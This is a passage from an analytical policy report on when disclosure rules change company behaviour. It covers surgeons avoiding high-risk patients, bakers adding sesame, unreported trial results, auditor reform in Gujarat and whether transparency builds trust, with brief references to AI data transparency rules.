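In the two most convincing cases, fracking and the Chinese experiment, the public could look up measurements of the pollution. This gave campaigners evidence that a company couldn't easily dispute. But public measurements also let researchers detect a success. Disclosure may sometimes have worked just as well where nobody could check the result, so the link between measurement and success is probably weaker than it looks from these cases.

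Local people also need to be able to organise. Fracking disclosures had more effect where environmental groups already existed, and those groups grew afterwards. Toxic releases in Massachusetts showed no such pattern. People affected by climate change are too scattered to pressure a particular cement works, which may be why competitors and legislators mattered more in Tomar's study.

The evidence is strongest for the role of intermediaries that bring information to people with power over the polluter. Journalists and campaign groups did this for fracking, financial reports brought mine accidents to investors' attention, and volunteers turned Chinese monitoring data into complaints. The French carbon reports had no audience with that power, and many companies did not write them.

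The polluter must also be able to afford the remedy. Bonetti and colleagues cite estimates that better well construction costs an extra $800,000 and proper wastewater handling an extra $1.6 million, for a well that costs $4 million to $12 million. They call this manageable, though together the two add 20 to 60 percent to the cost of a well. Operators could probably cut salt by 14 percent with cheaper steps, such as handling tanks and trucks more carefully. For the median company in the British carbon study, cutting emissions by a tenth would cost at most about €10 million a year, even at a very high price of €100 a ton. None of these studies compared polluters facing cheap and expensive remedies, so they don't show how much cost public pressure can overcome. Even the largest changes they measured were small enough for a company to make while staying in the same business.

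## How firms improve the report instead of the conduct

A company under pressure over a published figure will usually look for the cheapest way to improve it, which is sometimes to behave better. But power companies apparently responded to the American greenhouse-gas reporting rule partly by moving emissions to plants that didn't have to report. In King County, the restaurant inspectors themselves seem to have improved the figures by citing fewer of the violations that counted toward them.

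### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several duties when it can measure only some of them. Americans were then debating whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had already given her geography class the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

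In the model, a worker has a limited amount of attention and doesn't mind which task it goes to. A bonus for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be. If those tasks matter enough, it may be best to pay a flat wage with no bonus, which at least gives the worker no reason to neglect any task.

Suppose a nursing home has 100 staff hours a week to divide between preventing falls and keeping residents company. The state publishes a score for falls, but nobody records company. Each task brings diminishing returns, so that *h* hours produce 10√*h* units of benefit to residents. A home that divides its time evenly produces:

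10√50 + 10√50 = 70.7 + 70.7 = 141.4

If publication leads the home to spend 90 hours on falls and 10 on company, it produces:

10√90 + 10√10 = 94.9 + 31.6 = 126.5

The published score has risen by a third, but the residents are about a tenth worse off. Publication might also make the home work harder overall. But if it still spends 10 hours a week keeping residents company, it would have to spend roughly 30 extra hours a week preventing falls to bring residents back to where they started.

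An employer who notices this problem can cut the bonus. A legislator has less control, because once the figure is public, newspapers and customers decide how strongly to react to it.

The distortion is harmless when the easiest way to improve the number is also what the law was meant to achieve. Trans fat labels came close to this, since a manufacturer that wanted a lower figure had to take trans fat out of the food. The manufacturer could still replace it with something just as unhealthy, so the label also needed to list saturated fat. Pressure to improve one measure can also improve unmeasured work when the two go together. For example, a hospital that cleans its wards to reduce infections also makes them more pleasant to stay in.

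### Surgeons who choose their patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rate of each hospital's heart bypass patients. Surgeons usually plan bypass operations in advance, so they have some say over whom they operate on. New York added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November. Death rates among New York's bypass patients fell, and several early studies credited the reports with a dramatic improvement in care.

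A surgeon can lower their published death rate by turning away high-risk patients, even if more patients die as a result. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, 80 with a 1 percent risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10 percent risk. The expected number of deaths is 2.8. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, it falls to 1.8 among 90 patients, and the expected death rate falls from 2.8 to 2 percent. But if those ten each have a 20 percent risk of dying without the operation, two of them will die on average instead of one. Total expected deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.8, while the surgeon's record includes only the 1.8 among patients who had surgery.

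Both states tried to prevent this with risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's results with those expected for patients that ill. But the data used for the adjustment may, for example, show only that a patient has diabetes, while the surgeon can see how bad it is. Even if the adjustment were right on average, bad luck could put a surgeon with few patients at the bottom of a public list after two or three unexpected deaths. In one survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

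Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a way to count the patients whom surgeons turned away. They used the records of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, to follow everyone hospitalized with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.8 million people. Because heart attacks are emergencies, patients nearly always stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so surgeons can't choose who is in this group. The researchers then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured how ill patients were beforehand by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

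By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4 to 5 percent healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons also did more bypasses, and all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients didn't get more bypasses, and they got fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. The share of them who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks became more common. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, since it appeared in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

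Earlier studies looked only at people who had bypass surgery and found that their death rate fell. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they found a drop of about one percentage point. The published measure improved while the sicker heart patients it was supposed to help fared worse.

Some patients did benefit. Severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better, and healthier patients had slightly less heart failure. But hospitals spent about 4 percent more per patient, although that increase was not statistically significant when the comparison was limited to neighbouring states.

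The harm to sicker patients is surprisingly large. Angioplasties among them fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, so missed operations couldn't explain the whole rise in heart failure even if every patient who missed one had been affected. The researchers point to delays in treatment and other changes in care they couldn't observe. Only two states published reports, so something else that changed in their hospitals during those years could also be part of the explanation. But the heart failure result held when the researchers compared the two states with their neighbours and allowed for earlier trends.

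The study also covers at most the first four years of each scheme, and the balance may have improved later as weak surgeons left or got better. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post that also draws on later research, concludes that public report cards lead to both patient selection and better quality, and that unpublished ones lead to neither. The economist Jonathan Kolstad reported in 2013 that Pennsylvania's surgeons had improved mainly because they learned how they compared with their colleagues, and much less because they feared losing patients. If so, showing surgeons their results privately might have achieved some of the benefit while giving them less reason to avoid sick patients.

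Better risk adjustment would have reduced the problem, though surgeons will probably always know things about a patient that a database doesn't record. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals report on all their heart attack patients, whatever treatment they received, so that refusing to operate couldn't improve a hospital's figures. California and Wisconsin did report by illness, and the researchers found no robust sign of selection there. That is only mildly encouraging, because those reports relied on cruder billing data and doctors may have mostly ignored them.

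### Bakers who added sesame

More than 1.6 million Americans are allergic to sesame, according to The Columbian's *Sesame is being newly added to some foods*. Since January 2023, federal law has required packaged food to clearly declare sesame as the ninth "major allergen". Manufacturers had sometimes listed it only under words such as "spices", and the law was meant to make shopping safer.

Firms must also keep a major allergen out of products that aren't supposed to contain it. This is hard for a bakery that makes seeded buns and plain bread on the same equipment. One food-safety specialist compared the task to removing all the sand from a beach. The bakery can stop using sesame altogether, or clean thoroughly between batches and risk a recall if some seeds get through. A "may contain sesame" warning doesn't excuse poor cleaning. Alternatively, the bakery can add a little sesame to the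 plain bread and declare it on the label, so that stray seeds are no longer a legal problem.

Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, searched a government database of ingredient lists to see how often producers did this. More than 95 percent of the products with sesame had contained it all along. But between 2017 and 2024 producers added it to 240 products, mostly in 2023, and removed it from 182. Nearly 70 percent of the additions were to breads and buns. Sesame flour, which hardly changes how a loaf looks or tastes, accounted for 20 percent of the additions but only 1 percent of the removals. It's hard to see why a baker would add it except for legal protection.

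These are small numbers in a database of hundreds of thousands of foods, though many of the products were major national brands. The removals were a real benefit, as were clearer labels on foods that had always contained sesame. In *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, Califf (2023), then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), noted that some manufacturers had set aside sesame-free factories or equipment. He disliked companies adding sesame but accepted that it was legal. The FDA later refused a campaign group's request to stop the practice. In *FDA misses opportunity to prevent food manufacturers from adding sesame*, the group's president, Lurie, called it a cheaper, easier and more dangerous way round the rules.

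In these cases, disclosure worked as its designers intended except in its outcome. The labels were true, and people with a strong reason to read them did so and avoided the bread, but they were left with less to choose from.

Bimbo Bakeries, which makes Sara Lee bread, also listed sesame on loaves whose recipes didn't include it. That is illegal, and in June 2024 the FDA (2024) warned the company that labelling is no substitute for preventing contamination. Bimbo refused to change its sesame labels, according to *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back on FDA sesame* (2024). It argued, according to Baking Business' *Cooperative approach required for sesame seed labeling rule challenges*, that other plants made the same loaves on lines that handled sesame, so a family that knew a brand as safe at home might buy it on a trip and get a loaf from one of those plants. The argument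 has some force, but labelling every loaf this way protects travellers at the expense of people avoiding sesame who live near a sesame-free plant and could safely eat its bread.

A labeling requirement alone would probably not have led bakers to add sesame, since a baker gains nothing by declaring an ingredient that customers want to avoid. Bakers added it to escape the duty to prevent contamination, which applied only to foods sold without sesame. Congress could have responded with another conduct standard, such as a ban on adding a major allergen merely to avoid that duty. Officials would have struggled to prove a baker's motive, so it might have been easier to give legal protection to bakers who cleaned to a set standard and printed an honest "may contain" warning.

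*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites sesame labeling as a warning for rules on AI training data, which developers could satisfy with descriptions too vague to be useful.

### Boards that compare salaries

Listed American companies have had to disclose their top executives' pay since the 1930s, partly in the hope that publicity would restrain it. Critics argue that disclosure has instead raised pay, because chief executives can see what their rivals earn and few boards want to suggest to shareholders that the person they hired is worth less than average.

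Suppose five similar companies pay their chief executives $4 million, $6 million, $8 million, $10 million and $12 million. Once the figures are public, the two companies that pay least raise their chief executives' pay to the middle figure, $8 million. Average pay rises from $8 million to $9.2 million, although nobody is doing a better job. If every board then aims slightly above the middle, pay keeps rising.

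In a 2016 paper, the economist Alexandre Mas found that disclosure did not generally lower chief executives' pay after the 1934 securities law made it public. Their pay rose relative to the incomes of other high earners. Pay at comparable companies became more alike, as one would expect if boards were copying one another, although the most extreme salaries became rarer.

Boards can also make high executive pay look normal in the report, without changing it, by comparing it with pay at unusually generous firms. Since 2006 American companies have had to name the firms they use as benchmarks, which should have embarrassed boards that did this. Michael Faulkender and Jun Yang found in 2013 that the practice continued, and that it became more common at companies with weaker oversight from boards and shareholders.

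Disclosure can't explain most of the long rise in executive pay, however, because pay was public for decades before it took off in the 1980s. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier calculated in 2008 that executive pay and the value of large companies had both grown about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In their model, a bigger company gains more from a slightly better manager and will pay more to get one. That explanation fits the timing better, though copying could still have added to the increase.

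Publication had the opposite effect when voters were the audience. In 2010, after a scandal over officials' pay in the city of Bell, California made cities post their employees' salaries online. Mas found that top managers' pay fell by about 7 percent in cities disclosing it for the first time, relative to cities that already disclosed it. Managers also became much more likely to quit. Voters may have been reacting to large salaries more than to waste, since the cuts weren't concentrated where pay had been hard to justify.

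Disclosing pay to a different audience might therefore have prevented the upward pressure on company pay, but lower pay isn't necessarily better. Legislators would first have to decide whether they wanted salaries to be lower or closer to what the executives were worth.

### Listing the cheapest responses

Before passing a disclosure rule, a legislator can list the cheapest ways to make the report look better and check whether each one also serves the rule's aim. Suppose a city wants warmer flats and proposes to publish how many heating complaints each landlord receives. A landlord could lower the number by repairing the boilers, but it would be cheaper to answer the phone less often, record three calls about one boiler as a single complaint, or hint that tenants who complain won't get a new lease. These cheaper methods would improve the figure without warming any flats. If the city instead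 published temperatures it measured on unannounced visits, the landlord would find it much harder to improve the figure without heating the building.

Legislators cannot anticipate every response to a disclosure requirement, but firms often know how they will respond and may even say so. After an earlier allergen law passed in 2004, the FDA asked 59 food companies what they expected to do. The resulting report, as Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues recount, predicted that more labels would list allergens that manufacturers had added on purpose. In 2016 the press reported that Kellogg's planned to put peanut flour in crackers that had never contained peanuts. Congress still did not prevent this response when it passed the sesame law in 2021.

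## Checking, enforcing and keeping disclosure rules

A company that dislikes a disclosure rule can also ignore it or file a false report. Even a rule that prevents both may not last, because the companies it burdens can press the government to weaken it.

### Missing trial results

In the early 2000s the public learned that SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that became part of GlaxoSmithKline, had concealed trial results for its antidepressant paroxetine. According to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, the drug had not helped adolescents and had increased suicidal thoughts. A 2007 law requires the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within a year of completion.

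The first trials covered by the law's detailed rules had to report results in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed the database until September 2019. By then 4,209 trials were due to report. Sponsors had reported 40.9 percent of them on time and 63.8 percent at all. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, so many sponsors were reporting late rather than never. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018.

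More sponsors have reported since. An online tracker that DeVito helps to run showed results for 77.7 percent of 19,429 trials in October 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. The FDA reported a lower rate in April 2026, when it announced that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the database. The two counts probably differ because each relies on an estimate of which trials the law covers. Both include late reports, so the share of trials reported on time must be lower.

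The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, attribute most reporting failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. DeVito and colleagues' data give that explanation some support. The odds of reporting on time were three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and nearly twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. Companies with drugs to sell should have done worst if concealment were the main problem, although a company can post most of its results promptly and still hide the one that would hurt sales.

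When a report is missing, the FDA can send a warning called a pre-notice, then send a formal notice of noncompliance, and then fine the sponsor if it doesn't act within 30 days. Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices still showed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more notices, sent that October to Duchesnay and Addex.

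Campaigners petitioned the agency in 2023 to enforce the law more strictly. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but, citing its discretion, refused to start imposing fines. In March 2026 it emailed more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results seemed to be missing or stuck in quality review.

A reminder may be enough for a disorganised sponsor. Public Citizen notes that four of the first five sponsors to receive a formal notice had dealt with the problem by July 2023. Medical Xpress (2020) reports a proposal for research institutions to appoint a senior "transparency officer" and to consider complete reporting when they evaluate researchers. Neither measure would do much about a sponsor that is deliberately hiding a result.

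### The price of silence

A fine deters deliberate silence only if:

chance of paying × size of fine > gain from silence

Suppose a drug has failed a trial, and publishing the result would cost the company that makes it $2 million in sales. The FDA can fine the company $10,000 for each day it withholds the result, or $3.65 million for a year. The company will publish if it thinks the chance of paying a full year's fine is above about 55 percent (2 ÷ 3.65).

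The real chance is far lower. The FDA had issued eight formal notices in about five years when it wrote to sponsors about more than 3,000 trials, so there was roughly one notice for every 375 trials with a possible problem. If every notice had led to a year's fine, the expected penalty would have been:

$3.65 million ÷ 375 ≈ $9,700

At those odds, the fine would have to be $750 million to outweigh a $2 million gain. The estimate is crude because it compares five years of notices with the trials outstanding on one date, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

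The 30-day grace period weakens the deterrent further, because a company can hide a bad result until a formal notice arrives, then post it and normally pay nothing. Raising the daily fine wouldn't change this incentive, but fining companies for the time before the notice would. The grace period still makes sense for sponsors that forgot, so the extra fine might apply only to those that had already ignored a pre-notice.

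Anyone can see when a trial has no results in a public database, so detection isn't the obstacle. The FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in fines, according to the tracker. The agency told reporters that case-by-case enforcement takes more resources than automated email. A few well-publicised fines might be enough to change what sponsors expect, but nobody has tried this.

A fine can also be too small to deter companies from withholding information, even when detection is certain. France's €1,500 penalty for not publishing a carbon report probably costs a large company less than writing one. Withholding information can also help a company avoid lawsuits, which is why Shen and colleagues think AI developers may prefer paying a penalty to describing their training data.

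Penalties for missing disclosures are more likely when prosecutors are already investigating a more serious offense. In August 2026 the drug company Veloxis agreed to a settlement worth more than $46 million, most of it over alleged kickbacks. The total included $1.55 million over allegations that Veloxis knowingly failed to report payments to doctors that a separate law requires it to disclose. According to The National Law Review's *DOJ's $46M Veloxis Settlement Signals Deeper Scrutiny of Pharma Referral Arrangements*, this was the largest penalty so far under the disclosure law.

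### Food labels that nobody samples

A false report is harder to detect than a late one. Nearly every packaged food in an American shop carries a nutrition label, but a shopper can't taste whether a juice contains the amount of vitamin C listed on its label.

In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of foods and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues, citing the law professor Lisa Heinzerling for this figure, add that the agency obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry labels, later stopped testing random samples. *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that Heinzerling blames shrinking agencies and the influence of food producers.

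The 48 percent figure doesn't show how large the errors were or whether they made the food look healthier than it was, and vitamins may be harder to label accurately than fat or calories. Injunctions are also an incomplete measure of enforcement, because the FDA more often sends warning letters, like the one Bimbo Bakeries received about sesame. But the agencies gave up the best way to find out whether labels are accurate, which need not have been very expensive. A random sample of 300 products would estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points, even in a market with hundreds of thousands of products.

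Private lawsuits don't fill the gap. Consumers can't sue over a false food label under federal law, though they can under some states' laws. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims that harm them, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice. But competitors only have a reason to check claims that cost them sales, not mistakes that the whole industry makes.

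### Auditors in Gujarat

Governments often leave the checking to private auditors, whom the audited firm usually chooses and pays. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states.

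Since 1996 Gujarat's courts had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. An auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. Auditors needed certification and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

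The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
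- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent engineers to plants in the ordinary system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the engineers' back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors also placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

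Across all pollutants, the new system removed most false reports of compliance. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Overstatement | 29 points | 5 points |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

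About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those with reformed audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary audit system also account for part of the difference, and limiting the weight of their readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

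Reported pollution was higher under the reformed audits because the auditors had stopped hiding it, but actual pollution was lower. When a government improves its checks, worse figures in the first few years can be a sign that the reform is working.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times. Better information thus changed conduct only where a serious penalty was likely. The reports went to the regulator, not the public, so the experiment did not test whether honest audits would strengthen public pressure.

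Honest auditing also didn't increase the share of plants that filed. About 30 percent submitted no audit under either system, although the law allowed the regulator to shut them down for this. Some had closed or were disputing whether the law applied to them. But the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file, and better auditing doesn't improve information about plants that submit no audit.

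The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The other changes probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and with back-checks alone they would still have been competing for clients who wanted leniency.

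Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these estimates far from definitive. The regulator adopted random assignment, controlled fees and random checks in January 2015, according to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. Two years of results can't show whether plants eventually learned to bribe the checkers too. Auditing an AI company takes more judgement than measuring soot, but the same conflict of interest would arise under Illinois's audit duty if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

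### Why some rules last

Checks and penalties require money and political support, and firms have reason to oppose both. Suppose a disclosure rule costs 100 companies $1 million each and is worth $4 each to 50 million people. Its total benefits are twice its costs, but each company would save $1 million by defeating it, while few people would travel to a hearing to protect a $4 benefit. Fung and colleagues describe this as concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, and ask why any disclosure rule survives under these conditions, let alone improves.

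Disclosure rules have to improve just to remain useful, because markets change and companies find loopholes. American financial disclosure rules have improved for decades, though they began as a weak compromise. The securities acts of 1933 and 1934 exempted railway shares and all stock already issued, and left companies free to choose how to present their accounts. Companies didn't have to disclose which accounting methods they used until 1963.

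Congress and regulators mostly strengthened the financial disclosure system after a scandal or a crash. In the 1960s conglomerates bought other companies and chose accounting methods that made their earnings appear to jump. When their share prices collapsed, regulators and large investors demanded better information, and companies had to report results for separate product lines. After another market slump around 1970, the accounting profession replaced its weak standards board with one that had more staff and broader membership. In 2001 the energy trader Enron went from a market value of $77 billion to bankruptcy in about two months, and Congress then tightened the rules again.

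A crisis gives reformers an opportunity, but somebody must be ready to use it. Investors lose money when accounts mislead them, and pension funds and other large investors have the staff and influence to demand changes. Companies seeking capital also gain when investors trust published accounts. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure rules last when users benefit substantially, when organisations press for improvements on their behalf, or when some disclosers want better disclosure.

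In the case of hospitals, a shocking revelation achieved little without such support. In 1999 an expert panel reported that medical mistakes killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and its recommendations relied heavily on new disclosure systems. Three years later, Fung and colleagues could describe only efforts to create such a system. Patients rarely organise because they seldom know in advance that they will need a hospital, whereas hospitals already have associations that represent them.

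A rule can also weaken without being repealed. The food labeling rule became broader in 2006, when it added a line for trans fat, but officials no longer tested random samples. Few shoppers would notice the missing tests, and a legislator who restored them would get little credit.

Recent American climate rules fit this account only partly. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, required listed companies to disclose serious climate risks to their business, and larger ones to disclose their own important emissions. States and companies sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within weeks. In March 2025, after a change of government, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court. Six months later the Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending most of the greenhouse-gas reporting it requires.

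The EPA's programme had the weakness that Fung and colleagues describe, because manufacturers bore the cost while the benefits were spread across everyone affected by the climate. Manufacturers also dominated the comments that Tomar counted. No market crash had exposed hidden climate losses, so reformers never had an opening like the one Enron's collapse created.

The SEC's climate rule is harder to explain this way, because it was abandoned despite support from many large investors, the same kind of organised users who helped strengthen financial disclosure. The change of government probably mattered more than the balance of costs and benefits, which had not shifted much in a year. The rule was also easier to undo than the securities acts. It was an agency regulation that had never taken effect, so new commissioners could drop it without a vote in Congress, and companies had not yet built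 their reporting systems around it.

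## Whether disclosure builds trust

A disclosure rule can withstand opposition and make companies report accurately, yet still leave the public trusting them less. This is sometimes the right result, though politicians tend to count it as a failure.

Trusting a company means relying on it without a guarantee that it will behave well. A company is trustworthy if it behaves well, whether or not people trust it. Trust is well placed when people trust trustworthy companies and distrust untrustworthy ones.

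Disclosure can lower average trust while making people's judgements about whom to trust more accurate. Suppose a town has two dentists, one careful and one who reuses needles, and 60 of every 100 residents trust each of them. After an inspector publishes her findings, 65 in 100 trust the careful dentist and 5 in 100 trust the other. Average trust has fallen from 60 to 35 percent, but the share of correct judgements has risen from 50 percent (60 residents who trusted the careful dentist plus 40 who distrusted the careless one, out of 200 judgements) to 80 percent (65 plus 95). A survey that measured only trust in dentists would make the report look like a failure.

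Trust can also rise when it shouldn't. This may have happened among people in Washington, D.C., who read that their lead-contaminated water was safe. Accurate information can lower trust unfairly if readers judge it by the wrong standard. Hicks and Lobato discuss the worry that scientists who disclose their values will seem biased to people who think science should be free of values, even though the scientists' work hasn't changed.

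### O'Neill's argument

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued that openness was a poor remedy for public mistrust. The text comes from her Reith Lectures, a yearly series on BBC radio, which she gave when British hospitals, schools and universities were having to publish ever more about their performance. Her argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that other people will behave well, so at some point we have to trust someone. The aim should be to place trust with good judgement, not simply to have more of it.
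2. Good judgement requires some way of telling whether we are being deceived. We need to be able to trace a claim to its source and check it.
3. Deception damages trust much more than secrecy does. People trust friends and doctors without knowing everything about them, but they stop trusting someone who has lied to them.
4. Publication ends secrecy without stopping anyone from lying. It can even encourage evasion, as when a head teacher who expects others to read a reference writes a bland one.
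5. Publication also adds to a flood of claims that most readers can't check. They need somebody to sort the claims for them, which helps only if they already trust that person.

O'Neill concludes that more openness won't restore trust by itself and may damage it. She would rather have professionals explain their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it.

The fourth and fifth steps fit much of the evidence from other fields. Auditors in Gujarat filed the reports the law required, and those reports listed most factories as just under the pollution limit. People living near American factories could look up toxic emissions but apparently couldn't tell what the figures meant for them.

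Her historical evidence is weaker. She observes that trust seems to have fallen while openness increased, but many other things changed in those years. She also gives good reasons to doubt the polls. Many people who tell pollsters they distrust water companies still drink tap water, even though they could buy bottled. If polls are a poor guide to whether trust has fallen, they can't show that openness failed to raise it.

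The best reply to O'Neill is that a disclosure requirement can make deception harder by forcing a company to commit itself. Once the company has to publish a specific figure, a river monitor, a rival or a former employee may contradict it, and a court can punish it for a false statement. Openness also seems to make governments somewhat more honest. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed 187 studies and concluded that transparency is effective at reducing corruption but less effective at creating trust. Chen and Ganapati's meta-analysis, *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?*, found a reduction in corruption, but a slight one.

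O'Neill could accept most of this, since she wants people to have information they can check. But the reply limits her conclusion mainly to claims that no outsider can test, because her objection is weak against a figure that somebody else also measures. The "trust but verify" approach to AI regulation in California is based on the same idea.

### What happens when governments open up

Researchers have mostly studied trust in governments rather than companies. Wang and Guan's *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency raised trust in government, with an average effect of 0.13, which is small on any of the usual scales. If the figure is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in trust (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The effect was less favourable when people got the information online and when it concerned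 how officials reached a decision. It also varied nonlinearly with how much governments disclosed and how flattering the information was.

An average like this can hide opposite results. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran similar experiments on 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. In each country, some students read a government website (about air pollution in the Netherlands and identity theft in South Korea) and others read nothing. All the students then rated the government body's competence, honesty and concern for citizens on a five-point scale.

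Korean students who read a full account of how officials had made a decision rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower than students who had read nothing. A description of the good and bad sides of its policies lowered the rating by 0.4 points, and news of poor results lowered it by 1.06. News of good results did not raise it. Dutch students barely reacted. Openness did not significantly improve ratings of the government's honesty in either country.

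Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that culture explains the difference, because Koreans are more accepting of hierarchy and may have been shocked to find that their government was not all-knowing. But two countries are too few to establish that, the topic and level of government also differed, and the Korean comparisons involved only about 50 students each. The researchers also mention that Dutch students may have been more used to critical news about their government. If so, people may trust an institution less when the news is worse than they expected and more when it is better. The Korean result would then be a correction of an inflated opinion, but the experiment had no independent measure of the government's competence.

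*Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders?*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about public services changed attitudes and behaviour more when it was positive and when it came from a third party. The second finding fits O'Neill's view that readers look for a source they can believe.

Regulators who explained their decisions to the Dutch public gained a little trust. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, surveyed 1,546 people. Most read about a regulator that gave an offender a second chance and later imposed a penalty, while a control group read only a general description of the regulator. The story raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but had no significant effect on trust in the financial regulator. Overall, it accounted for about 2 percent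 of the variation in trust.

Giving reasons for the decision helped further only with the education inspectorate, which had fined a school. Respondents found that decision harder to accept than a penalty for a lender or a nursing home, so they may have paid more attention to the reasons. *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, an earlier set of experiments about decisions in schools, similarly found that decision makers could win acceptance by carefully justifying a choice afterwards, without making the whole process public. But the Dutch story showed each regulator being patient and then firm, and disclosing a blunder might have had the opposite effect.

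*Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) reports two survey experiments in which telling people about their right to government information did not raise trust, and in some cases slightly lowered it. The experiments tested whether having this right might reassure people, even though actual disclosures often disappoint them.

*Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024), the study closest to the rules in this report, tested whether targeted transparency affects trust in the industries that regulators oversee. It covered 5,303 people in the Netherlands and twelve ways of presenting information about consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear safety. On average, disclosure raised trust in the industry slightly, though the effect depended on the industry and the presentation.

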